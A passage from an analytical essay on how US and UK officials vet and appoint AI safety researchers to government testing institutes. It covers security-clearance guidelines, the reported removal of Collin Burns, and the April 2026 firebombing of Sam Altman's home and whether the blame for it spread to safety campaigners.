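Most later reports follow the Post. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to the administration and to Burns's ties to Anthropic, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the director was "hired and then fired within days". Transformer more cautiously describes antipathy toward Anthropic as part of the explanation. These reports may all rely on the same few officials who talked to the Post, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Still, the explanation fits the timing of the dispute, and the department does not seem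 to have offered another.

If the Post was right, this was affiliation screening, which means refusing or removing someone because of an employer, funder or movement, outside the formal vetting rules. None of the accounts quotes any opinion Burns held about catastrophe, accuses him of anything unlawful or mentions effective altruism. He had also given up his shares, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but that did not help. Officials apparently objected to his having worked for the company, which he could not change.

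The tie mattered because of who was in power. Christiano, who was appointed under Biden, also had a tie to Anthropic. He was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors, until he stepped down in April 2024 to join the institute. That didn't stop Raimondo from appointing him, and it evidently didn't make the Trump administration remove him. One can only guess why the administration tolerated Christiano but not Burns. Christiano was already there when the dispute began, and he was an expert in the middle of the organisation, whereas Burns would have become the public face of the government's AI testing during the dispute. Political acceptability plausibly matters more in more visible posts, but two cases are not enough to establish that.

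The episode also suggests that officials don't share a single view of who is moderate. The Commerce Department chose Burns, presumably knowing his background, and if the Post was right, the White House overruled it. A researcher could satisfy the agency that wanted to hire them and still be rejected by officials they had never met.

Fall, the replacement, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so the administration knew his record. Even so, he resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July.

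Burns lost the job in the same month that a man allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home. Nobody in either account connects the two events, and the dispute with Anthropic began before the attack. The timing is therefore weak evidence that officials kept safety researchers out because of the violence, which would have supported premise 5.

### British appointments and Yoshua Bengio

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Two months later the British government chose him to chair the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, so ministers were probably not looking for someone who made modest claims about risk.

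Some of the institute's senior staff came from the same small circle as Christiano and Burns. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2018 he wrote a paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, about having two AI systems argue so that a human judge could work out which was telling the truth. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, helped build the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford with effective altruist funding, and then worked on governance at OpenAI. According to Transformer, by July 2026 she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

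On paper, Leung's connection to effective altruism is closer than anything in the reports about Burns, yet she has been advising a Labour prime minister. The Conservatives gave Hogarth his job, so such appointments haven't depended on one party.

Britain may have had less to quarrel about. A job at OpenAI or Anthropic looks to a British minister more like useful experience than service to a domestic enemy. The institute has also had people from the security services in senior posts, including a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, who Transformer reports became interim director in September 2025. Ministers may more readily accept researchers who worry about AI when someone from the intelligence world is in charge of them, though no minister appears to have said so.

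Yoshua Bengio's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that access requires modest claims. Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on the methods behind modern AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That May he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government announced at its AI Safety Summit that he would chair an international scientific report on AI safety, which the government was still citing in 2025.

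Bengio's eminence probably helped, since a government can quote a Turing Award winner without explaining who he is. The job also limited how he could use his opinions. The International AI Safety Report summarises research by many experts, sets out where they disagree and makes no policy recommendations, and a panel nominated by about 30 countries advises on it. Officials could accept Bengio's personal estimate of the danger because the report had to cover other experts' views too. Testing also limits the influence of personal opinion, because colleagues can check whether a model helps the tester to make a nerve agent, whatever the tester believes about the risk of catastrophe. So officials may care less about how frightened a researcher is than about whether the fear affects the work.

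This reasoning has a serious weakness because famous appointments are the only ones anyone can study. An official who quietly drops a junior candidate for sounding alarmed in an interview leaves no record. Christiano, Hogarth and Bengio were all prominent before governments wanted them, so their success is weak evidence of how an unknown 25-year-old with the same opinions would fare. These cases show that people who make stark claims can still be appointed, without showing whether the claims hurt their chances.

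### The test that decided each case

Governments generally appoint people they find politically acceptable, so it is close to true by definition that appointees pass this test. Political acceptability explains an outcome only when someone can identify a political reason separate from the appointment itself, as with the Anthropic dispute. Scarce expertise or reputation better explains most of the other outcomes, and neither is one of the four tests.

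| Person | Claims about risk | Methods | Ties that someone could hold against them | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, appointed 2024 | Stark | Lawful | Effective altruism, OpenAI, Anthropic | Staff reportedly objected to his ties, but Raimondo wanted his expertise |
| Collin Burns, removed 2026 | Not an issue in the reports | Lawful | Anthropic, OpenAI | Political acceptability, because of his tie to Anthropic, if the Post was right |
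| Ian Hogarth, appointed 2023 | Stark | Lawful | Investments in AI companies | No test kept him out |
| Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung | Not an issue | Lawful | OpenAI for both, effective altruist funding for Leung | No test kept them out, and few people had their expertise |
| Yoshua Bengio, chosen 2023 | Stark | Lawful | Campaigners for a pause | No test kept him out, and his reputation probably helped |

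None of these decisions was based on violence or sympathy with it. This is only weak evidence that officials overlook unlawful methods, because everyone in the table has the same entry under methods. Testing this would require a candidate who had used unlawful methods, and such people do not generally apply to NIST. It seems very unlikely that any government would give such a person a model without safeguards.

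The more realistic danger is to researchers who have never broken a law. Burns lost the job within days, and the only known objection to him was that he had worked for a company the White House disliked. If an attack ever made the whole AI safety community as unwelcome in Washington as Anthropic was in April 2026, a clean record would probably protect other researchers no better than it protected Burns.

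## What security vetting asks and whom it could exclude

None of the accounts of Collin Burns's removal mentions a failed security check. If the Washington Post was right, the White House removed him without using the government's formal procedure for deciding whom to trust. Premise 3 claims that this procedure lets officials exclude people who do not seem moderate. The American rules, which are public, only partly support that claim. They could count against a researcher who sat peacefully in a company's doorway, but they contain almost nothing that applies to one who merely makes alarming predictions.

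### Two decisions about one applicant

An American agency that wants to hire a safety researcher may have to make two decisions about that person. One is whether the person is suitable, meaning that they have the character and conduct a government job requires. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, sets the criteria for suitability. The other is whether the person can see classified information or hold a sensitive position, and most people call a favourable decision a security clearance. OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) tells agencies to keep the two decisions separate, although a single incident can raise concerns in both.

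OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) lists ten suitability factors, including crime, dishonesty, unpaid taxes, illegal drug use and violent conduct. None is about whom a person associates with. The closest is taking part in activities designed to overthrow the government by force, which applies only to "knowing and willful" participants.

These rules became stricter on 30 July 2026. Until then, OPM could act against a serving employee only for lying to get the job. It can now act on any of the factors, including conduct after the appointment. A researcher at the US centre who broke the law at a protest could therefore lose their job and be barred from the whole federal government. The agency would have to investigate first, because OPM does not accept raw allegations.

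Clearance decisions follow the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which bind every executive branch agency and cover contractors, consultants and grantees as well as employees. RAND, a policy research organisation, advises anyone considering a sensitive job to read them in full. A post can be "sensitive" even if its holder never sees a classified document, provided that person could seriously damage national security. Someone who tests models that lack safeguards plausibly fits that description. Even in a post that is not sensitive, a researcher without a clearance could not take part in the centre's classified tests.

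The official who decides, called an adjudicator, must consider all reliable information about the person, past and present, favourable and unfavourable. But the guidelines require adjudicators to resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security.

### Association and sympathy

Applicants for a security clearance have long filled in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire with a section on associations. ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Company You Keep* (2022) quotes a question about whether the applicant has ever belonged to an organisation they knew was dedicated to overthrowing the government by force. ClearanceJobs' *Extremist Groups and Your Clearance* (2020) quotes another, about membership of organisations that use or advocate violence to discourage people from exercising their legal rights. This second question covers only applicants who joined with "the specific intent to further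 such action". PauseAI condemns violence, so a member can truthfully answer no to both questions.

A newer form with simpler questions is slowly replacing this one. The new form also has a section on associations. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), published by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, lists a little over 300 submissions of the new form between April and June 2026.

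An applicant who truthfully answers no has not necessarily finished with the subject, because the guidelines go further than the form. Guideline A, on allegiance to the United States, covers support for terrorism, sabotage or sedition against the country, and also "association or sympathy" with people who commit them. It then extends to association or sympathy with anyone who advocates, threatens or uses violence, or uses "any other illegal or unconstitutional means", in an effort to:

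1. overthrow or influence a federal, state or local government;
2. prevent officials from doing their jobs;
3. take revenge for wrongs they blame on a government; or
4. prevent other people from exercising their legal rights.

An attack on an AI executive does not fit easily under terrorism "against the United States", because the victim is a private citizen, but it could fit the longer list. Building AI is legal, so violence intended to frighten people out of doing it would probably come under the fourth purpose. An attack intended to scare Congress into banning AI would come under the first.

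Guideline A's phrase about other illegal means is the most troublesome for campaigners, because a peaceful sit-in on private property is usually illegal. Read literally, the phrase could raise a concern about anyone who sympathises with people who hold sit-ins to influence the government. That would include admirers of the civil rights movement, so adjudicators presumably don't read it so literally, but one who wanted a reason to refuse someone could still use it.

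"Sympathy" is also ambiguous, which affects premise 4. Many safety researchers would say that the man who attacked Altman's home was right to fear AI but wrong to attack anyone. It is unclear whether this counts as sympathy with a person who uses violence, because the guidelines define neither "association" nor "sympathy". In a commentary on the clearance rules, Henderson (2019) interprets Guideline A as covering unlawful speech and action. On that reading, a researcher can share an attacker's forecast without raising a concern. This seems the better reading, since otherwise any opinion could become suspect because a criminal held it, but adjudicators don't have to follow a commentator's interpretation.

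Guideline A lists conditions that can lessen a concern. One covers people who did not know about a person's or group's unlawful aims and cut ties on learning of them. Another covers brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest. A third applies when so much time has passed, or the circumstances were so unusual, that the association no longer casts doubt on the person's reliability. Adjudicators must also consider whether someone took part knowingly, how old they were, what motivated them and whether they are likely to do it again. Several of these would count in favor of someone who read a violent forum to study extremism.

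No guideline covers a person's estimate of how dangerous AI is. The paragraph on discrimination names race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation, but not political opinion. The guidelines themselves don't rule out opinion as a ground for refusal, though other laws protect speech and political affiliation.

Several of the other twelve guidelines may cause safety researchers more trouble than Guideline A does. Guideline B covers foreign friends, colleagues and housemates if they create a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, which is likely to come up in a research community spread between California, London and Oxford. Guideline H covers illegal drugs. Guideline L covers outside work, even unpaid, for any organisation that publishes on defence or "protected technology", which could describe many AI policy groups. Giving up the outside work can resolve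 that last concern. These guidelines can exclude a person with moderate views, so a refusal of clearance is hard to interpret even when it is public.

### British clearances

In job notices from 2024 and 2025, UK AISI required the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions. It also strongly preferred people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, which adds a search of police and MI5 records. Some posts needed a higher level of clearance. The next level is Security Check, which is for regular access to secret material and also covers the applicant's finances. The highest level in common use is Developed Vetting, which involves a long and intrusive interview.

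The long-standing statement of British vetting policy excludes from the most sensitive work anyone involved in, or associated with, espionage, terrorism, sabotage, or attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy "by political, industrial or violent means". It also excludes current and recent members of any organisation that has advocated any of these. More broadly, it excludes people whose association with an organisation, or with any of its members, raises reasonable doubts about their reliability.

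This last clause goes further than Guideline A in one respect, because it does not require the organisation to be violent. A department could apply it to a researcher with close friends in a group that encourages AI company employees to leak documents. Whether one violent member of a peaceful group would raise "reasonable doubts" about all the others is a matter of judgement, but that conclusion would be harder to justify for a group of thousands than for a group of twelve.

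A foreign researcher may have difficulty simply because they have not lived in Britain long enough. Departments normally expect about three years' residence for a Counter-Terrorist Check and five for a Security Check, because it is difficult to check on someone's life abroad.

### Rules that apply to groups

Vetting assesses people individually, but two other official instruments deal with groups, so they are more relevant to the fear that one attacker could discredit everyone.

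In March 2024 the British government, then Conservative, published a new definition of extremism. It covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms, to undermine or replace liberal parliamentary democracy, or to intentionally create a "permissive environment" for others to do either. The definition is meant to guide ministers and officials on which groups to meet, fund and otherwise engage with, and falling under it is not a crime. UK AISI is part of a government department, so a group that fell under the definition could expect to lose its meetings there.

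A campaign for a pause in AI development is far from meeting this definition, because it works within parliamentary democracy by asking Parliament to pass a law. A group that praised attacks on AI researchers would be much closer. Forum organisers who left up threats might also be closer, although the definition requires them to have intended to help.

The definition concerns a group's ideology, so one member's crime should not be enough to meet it. But opponents can blame the ideology itself, as Dossier did after the attack on Altman's home. An official who agreed that the ideology was violent would already accept most of what the definition requires. The policy created no appeals process for groups, so they would have to challenge the decision in court.

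The American memorandum is more aggressive. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The official text, the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), describes political violence as the product of organised campaigns. It claims that these campaigns often begin by dehumanising particular people in places that include "anonymous chat forums". It directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate the participants and any funders, officers and employees of organisations that sponsor or otherwise aid and abet them.

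The memorandum mentions neither AI nor security clearances. The motives it lists, such as hostility to capitalism, Christianity and traditional views of the family, are not those of people who fear superintelligence. Still, officials could apply much of it to any cause. It instructs the attorney general to treat politically motivated trespass and "civil disorder" as domestic terrorism priorities, alongside assault and rioting. Blocking the entrance to an AI company could qualify as trespass.

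The attorney general may also recommend that the president designate a group a "domestic terrorist organization" if its members engage in domestic terrorism. Federal law defines this as requiring acts dangerous to human life, so it could cover a firebombing but not an ordinary sit-in. But the memorandum does not require the group to have approved of its members' acts, or set how many members must have taken part. This provision is the closest the American rules come to an official version of premise 4.

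The effect of a designation is less clear. American law has a procedure for banning support for foreign terrorist organisations but no general equivalent for domestic ones, and the memorandum requires officials to follow existing law. Even so, an adjudicator applying Guideline A to a member of a designated group would find it hard to ignore the label. The applicant would then have to show that they did not know about the group's unlawful aims or that they had cut ties with it.

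Funding may be the more immediate weakness. DLA Piper's *NSPM-7* (2025), a law firm's note for clients, warns of added enforcement risks and reports that the Treasury and the tax authorities planned to use their investigative and financial tools. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) objects that the president had in effect added charities and activists to his list of enemies within. AI safety work depends heavily on a few donors, so an investigation of one funder could disrupt dozens of organisations that had never heard of the suspect, even if no one lost a clearance.

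### Three invented applicants

The three people below are hypothetical, and their outcomes are interpretations of the rules, not records of real cases. All three want to test models at the US centre, in posts that require a clearance. Each goes through formal vetting, then affiliation screening, which happens outside the formal rules.

**The chat member** spent two years on a public chat server for people worried about AI, mostly discussing research papers. A man who later firebombed an executive's house also posted there. He once replied to her with a link, and she thanked him.

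On the form, she can truthfully deny belonging to a violent organisation. An investigator who finds the exchange could raise it as an association under Guideline A, or under Guideline E, which covers personal conduct, including association with criminals. Neither concern is likely to last, because she did not know what he was planning and both guidelines treat ignorance as a reason for leniency. Her case would be harder to defend if she had written after the attack that he had a point, or had kept up a friendly correspondence with him while he was in jail.

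She could also ruin her own case by lying about the chat server, which would be far more dangerous to her than having used it. Suppose she panics, deletes her messages and tells the investigator that she never used the server. Under Guideline E, deliberately misleading an investigator is a concern in itself, and a refusal to answer truthfully will "normally" end in rejection. OPM warns on the form that people who withhold or falsify information risk removal, debarment and prosecution.

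Affiliation screening would require none of this evidence. An official could see her name in a news report about the server and choose another candidate without reading her messages. She would have no chance to explain that the relationship consisted only of a link to a paper.

The protester and eleven other people blocked the entrance to an AI company's office for an hour. Police arrested him for trespass, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

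He has a more serious problem with formal vetting, because he broke the law himself. Guideline J, on criminal conduct, covers credible evidence of a crime even if no one brought charges. One peaceful offence several years ago would probably not disqualify him. A recent arrest would be worse, as would a conviction that left him on probation, which Guideline J lists as a separate concern. Read literally, Guideline A might also apply, since he used illegal means to stop people from going to their lawful jobs.

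Adjudicators have to consider whether the conduct is likely to recur, and this would be the difficult part of his interview because he may still think the blockade was right. If he says so, the adjudicator could reasonably wonder whether he would also act on his conscience by publishing a secret test result. He could reply that he acted in public, waited for the police and gave his real name, which is roughly the opposite of what a leaker does. Both arguments are reasonable, but under the rules doubt counts against him.

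If he already worked for the government when he blocked the door, his agency would probably learn of the arrest quickly. Agencies have been replacing periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which checks records throughout a person's career and sends an alert when it finds something. His managers could then discipline him, review his clearance or refer him to OPM under the July rule.

He would fare no better under affiliation screening, which would also flag his friend, who stood on the pavement with a banner and broke no law. Formal vetting would raise few concerns about her beyond her friendship with him.

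**The signatory** put her name to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. She then worked for three years at a company that is now in dispute with the White House. She left on good terms and sold her shares.

Formal vetting should be easiest for her. Signing a letter is lawful, and no guideline treats a domestic employer as suspect because a president is angry with it. The letter asked every developer to pause, so it is weak evidence that she favours another country, though a hostile adjudicator might argue that a pause would help China and that she therefore puts its interests above America's. Breaking a confidentiality agreement with her old employer, if she had done so, would be a legitimate concern under Guideline E. Otherwise, the investigators would probably spend more time on her foreign friends than on her opinions.

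She could fare the worst of the three under affiliation screening, because Burns reportedly lost the director's job over the same kind of employment history.

Formal vetting and affiliation screening can therefore rank the same people in opposite orders. Formal vetting is hardest on the protester, who broke a law, and easiest on the signatory. Under affiliation screening, the order depends on whom officials are angry with at the time. The signatory may fare worst during a dispute with a company, and the chat member may fare worst after a firebombing. Premise 3 is right that vetting can exclude people for unlawful methods, and it can also exclude some who only associate with lawbreakers. But it is a slow and clumsy way to exclude people who merely *seem* extreme, and officials with discretion over appointments have easier ways to do that.

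### Refusals that nobody has to explain

The official procedure at least produces a decision that someone can challenge. When an agency denies or revokes a clearance, the guidelines entitle the person to any review available under a 1995 executive order. That review normally includes a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel. But the agency has the final say, and the guidelines create no right that a court can enforce. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely question the merits of a refusal.

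Appeals over suitability became less independent in September 2026. OPM's *Suitability Action Appeals* (2026) moved them from the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency that hears federal employees' cases, to OPM. OPM argued that this would make appeals faster and more rigorous, but an employee whom OPM decides to remove must now appeal to OPM. The manual's heading for this part of the process includes the words "No Judicial Review".

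According to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules, a person can appeal a finding of unsuitability only if it led to a formal suitability action. These actions are removal, debarment and cancellation of eligibility. An agency that simply hires another candidate has taken none of them, so the rejected applicant has no formal decision to appeal.

Britain has a similar gap. Employees and contractors who lose a Security Check or Developed Vetting clearance can eventually appeal to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, but outside job applicants, whom premise 3 is mostly about, can't.

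Delay is even harder to challenge than a refusal. According to the Performance Accountability Council, American background investigations for high-risk posts took an average of 82 days between April and June 2026. The fastest 90 per cent took an average of 67 days, which implies that the slowest tenth averaged around 217 days. The backlog grew over the same period, to about 121,000 cases.

In the sixth month of vetting, the chat member would not know why she had heard nothing. An investigator might be waiting for a reply from a foreign university, her file might have stalled because a form was incomplete, or someone might have read about the server and told the agency not to hurry. If she gave up and took a job at a university, the government would have no refusal to record, because she withdrew. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have abandoned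 government work over the vetting process, and that people regularly complain about not knowing the status of their case. It introduced a tracking service in early 2026, which can show an applicant that a case is still open but will not necessarily show why.

The government's own figures are not good enough to settle the question either. ExecutiveGov reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that more than 60 per cent of selected data used to oversee clearances in fiscal 2024 was not sufficiently reliable. Even perfect records of refusals and delays would miss the candidates whom agencies never submitted for vetting. An agency has to sponsor anyone who seeks a clearance, and it can choose not to without giving a reason.

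Detecting affiliation screening would require comparing applicants with similar qualifications but different ties. At an organisation as small as the US centre, there may be only a few such applicants in a year, and each knows only their own result. The agency that runs most background investigations plans to begin a survey in December 2027 about people's experience of vetting, but it will not include researchers whom an official ruled out before vetting began.

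## The attacks of April 2026 and what followed for the institutes

There is no record of the researchers whom officials quietly pass over, but an attack has a date, so channels of access can be compared before and after it. If premises 4 and 5 are right, an attack should make safety researchers look more extreme to the people who control access, and some channels should then close. The nearest case so far is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026. Critics blamed people who warn about extinction, but less than a month after the attack, the US centre announced agreements to test models from more companies than before.

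### The firebomb and the prosecution

Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The firebomb set a gate alight, security staff put out the fire, and nobody reported an injury. He then allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters, saying he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

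The evidence that he feared extinction is fairly strong. Police found a document on him, which FBI agent Villalobos (2026) describes in a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*. One part concerns "our impending extinction" and the risk that AI poses to humanity. Another names AI executives and investors, and prosecutors say it advocates killing them. The Decoder reports that he had also published six long posts online between January and March, including one about human extinction called "A Eulogy for Man". The agent's statement only had to justify an arrest, so it leaves out some of what investigators knew.

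The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes incendiary devices. Neither is a terrorism charge. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, separately charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device.

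His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who might have helped him.

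On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which suspends a prosecution during treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. In late October, Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) still reported that he had pleaded not guilty to both the state and the federal charges.

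The two sides disagree about whether he meant to kill anyone, but they apparently agree that he feared AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported that his lawyer said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger. She was trying to help him, but her description ties him more closely to AI safety campaigning than the campaigners themselves do.

### What connected him to campaigners

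PauseAI says that Moreno-Gama joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages there and had no other involvement with the group. In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". A moderator found the message ambiguous and warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. According to PauseAI, none of his messages explicitly called for violence.

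PauseAI banned the suspect's account after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages as part of its normal ban procedure. The moderator stopped on realising that investigators might want them. Deleting the messages just after his arrest could easily have looked like a cover-up.

He had also joined the public forum of Stop AI, a separate protest group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, he was told firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum several months before the attack (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Both groups had an obvious reason to play down the connection, but their accounts are specific enough for investigators to check against the messages.

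If the accounts are accurate, both groups did roughly what a moderate organisation should do when a stranger hints at violence. They still appeared in the coverage. The Decoder first reported that the accused man was "likely" a PauseAI follower, then added the group's denial in a second update dated the same day. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer" in its headline. The label is defensible, since "doomer" is a common and usually unflattering word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. But two years earlier, a headline had used the same word for Paul Christiano, who was about to start testing models for the government.

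Christiano and Moreno-Gama have almost nothing in common except a fear of AI, but a reader who knows only the headlines uses the same word for both. This is a small example of the mechanism behind premise 4.

### Stop AI's protests and the scare of November 2025

OpenAI had already had one alarm involving an anti-AI campaigner. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs a separate organisation, PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had "kicked them out" because they wanted to engage in illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. The two men joined protests against OpenAI, and Reichstadter also held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

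That month OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of the group during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Goldman's article reports no attack by him, and he was still missing in mid-April 2026. Reichstadter went to jail in early December for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

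In one respect, the scare tests premise 4 better than the firebomb does, because Kirchner had co-founded a protest group, whereas Moreno-Gama had only posted on other people's servers. OpenAI had good reason to become warier of people who fear AI, yet it kept its testing agreement with the US centre and renegotiated it by the following May. The threat may have been too vague to change anything, or the company may have easily distinguished the protesters at its offices from the government scientists who test its models. If the second explanation is right, the damage spreads less far than premise 4 implies.

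Elmore had expelled the radicals early, as people usually advise moderates to do. She also told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being linked with extreme views. This gave her a good answer for reporters after the firebombing, but they still asked. Goldman's article discusses PauseAI and Stop AI together because both faced the same questions.

### Two shootings with different or unclear motives

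Two shootings within a few days of the firebombing often appear in the same news stories, but neither has a known connection to the fear that AI will cause human extinction.

On 6 April somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier a city commission had approved a zoning change for a 500-million-dollar data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson supported the project, but residents worried about pollution and its use of water and energy. Police called the shooting a targeted attack, but according to Exame no arrest was known by late October. The attacker is unidentified, so the note is the best evidence of motive, and it suggests a planning dispute.

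On 12 April someone fired a shot from a moving vehicle outside Altman's home. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* called this a second attack on the house. But The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco* reported that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, an offence that does not require intent to hurt anyone. It is unclear whether they knew whose house it was.

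Axios acknowledged that there was no clear trend of AI-related violence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, later studied the Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing. According to Exame, CSIS found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign. It classified both attacks as terrorism, however, which it defines as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating a wider public.

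Some of the people who grant access may not have noticed these distinctions. An official who saw three incidents in seven days, two of them at the same address, could easily have concluded that opponents of AI were turning violent. That impression would support premise 4, even though fear of extinction probably explains only one of the three incidents.

### The dispute over blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed the people who warn of extinction. She told Goldman that when prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that everyone is about to die, it "should not be surprising" that someone takes extreme action. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She also thought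 the lockdown at OpenAI in November had been a warning. Dossier's article had likewise blamed the ideas behind the attack.

The suspect's writings partly support this argument, because he described his cause in the same terms as peaceful campaigners. But many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, so the warnings can be at most a small part of the explanation. Ward's claim that he was suffering from acute psychosis would weaken the argument further if a court accepts it, but wouldn't refute it, since a person in a psychotic episode can still fix on other people's ideas.

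The same argument applies to the companies. Axios noted that AI's own creators describe the technology in increasingly existential terms, and Altman signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Yoshua Bengio. If frightening language makes the speaker responsible for what a frightened listener does, Altman would be partly responsible for the attack on his own home, which is a strange conclusion. A critic could correctly reply that Yudkowsky's warnings are far more insistent than Altman's, but the objection is then to how often and how forcefully someone gives such warnings, and people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

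In a blog post soon after the attack, Altman first linked it to a critical New Yorker profile of him, which he had called "incendiary", though he later withdrew the word. He also wrote that people's fear of AI was justified and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". His view matters more than most because his company decides whether outsiders may test its models. But he published the post before anything was publicly known about who had thrown the firebomb or why, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about safety campaigners once he knew.

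Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that groups asking for regulation or a pause are clearly different from those that want to destroy technology by force. He worries more about unanswered grievances. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after people in power ignored their complaints about machinery. He recommends talking to critics of AI because ignoring them can feed resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour.

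The campaign group PauseAI similarly warned that if worried people have no peaceful outlet, some may act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought this made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

If they are right, closing channels after an attack would be counterproductive. But this conclusion suits groups that want more members, and the suspect's case fits it poorly. He had found two peaceful groups, and Stop AI says he left its forum once he learned that he couldn't talk about violence there. Neither a job at an institute nor a testing agreement is the kind of outlet that would have helped him. Lubrano's argument is a better reason for politicians to meet protesters than for companies to share models with government evaluators.

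In Goldman's article, the blame falls on PauseAI, Stop AI and Yudkowsky, and nobody mentions the testing institutes. Premise 4 requires the blame to spread twice, from the suspect to campaigners and then from campaigners to researchers who have never joined a protest. The events of April 2026 are good evidence that blame can spread to campaigners. The evidence that it spread to researchers is much weaker, and the clearest example, Dossier's, came from someone with no power over access.

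### What officials did

The press release announcing the federal charges quotes three officials. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said violence could not be the norm for expressing disagreement, whether about politics or technology. Matt Cobo, who was running the FBI's San Francisco office, said the bureau would not tolerate threats against the country's "innovation leaders". Craig Missakian, the US attorney, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the attacker wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* omitted this condition. None of the three officials mentioned AI safety organisations, their funders or the institutes.

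Missakian's condition matters because treating the attack as domestic terrorism could allow officials to designate a group under President Trump's 2025 memorandum. PauseAI and Stop AI both say Moreno-Gama was never a member. If trial evidence contradicted them, or police traced an accomplice to an organised group, officials would have a formal way to hold one man's crime against other people, including anyone in the group who applied for a clearance.

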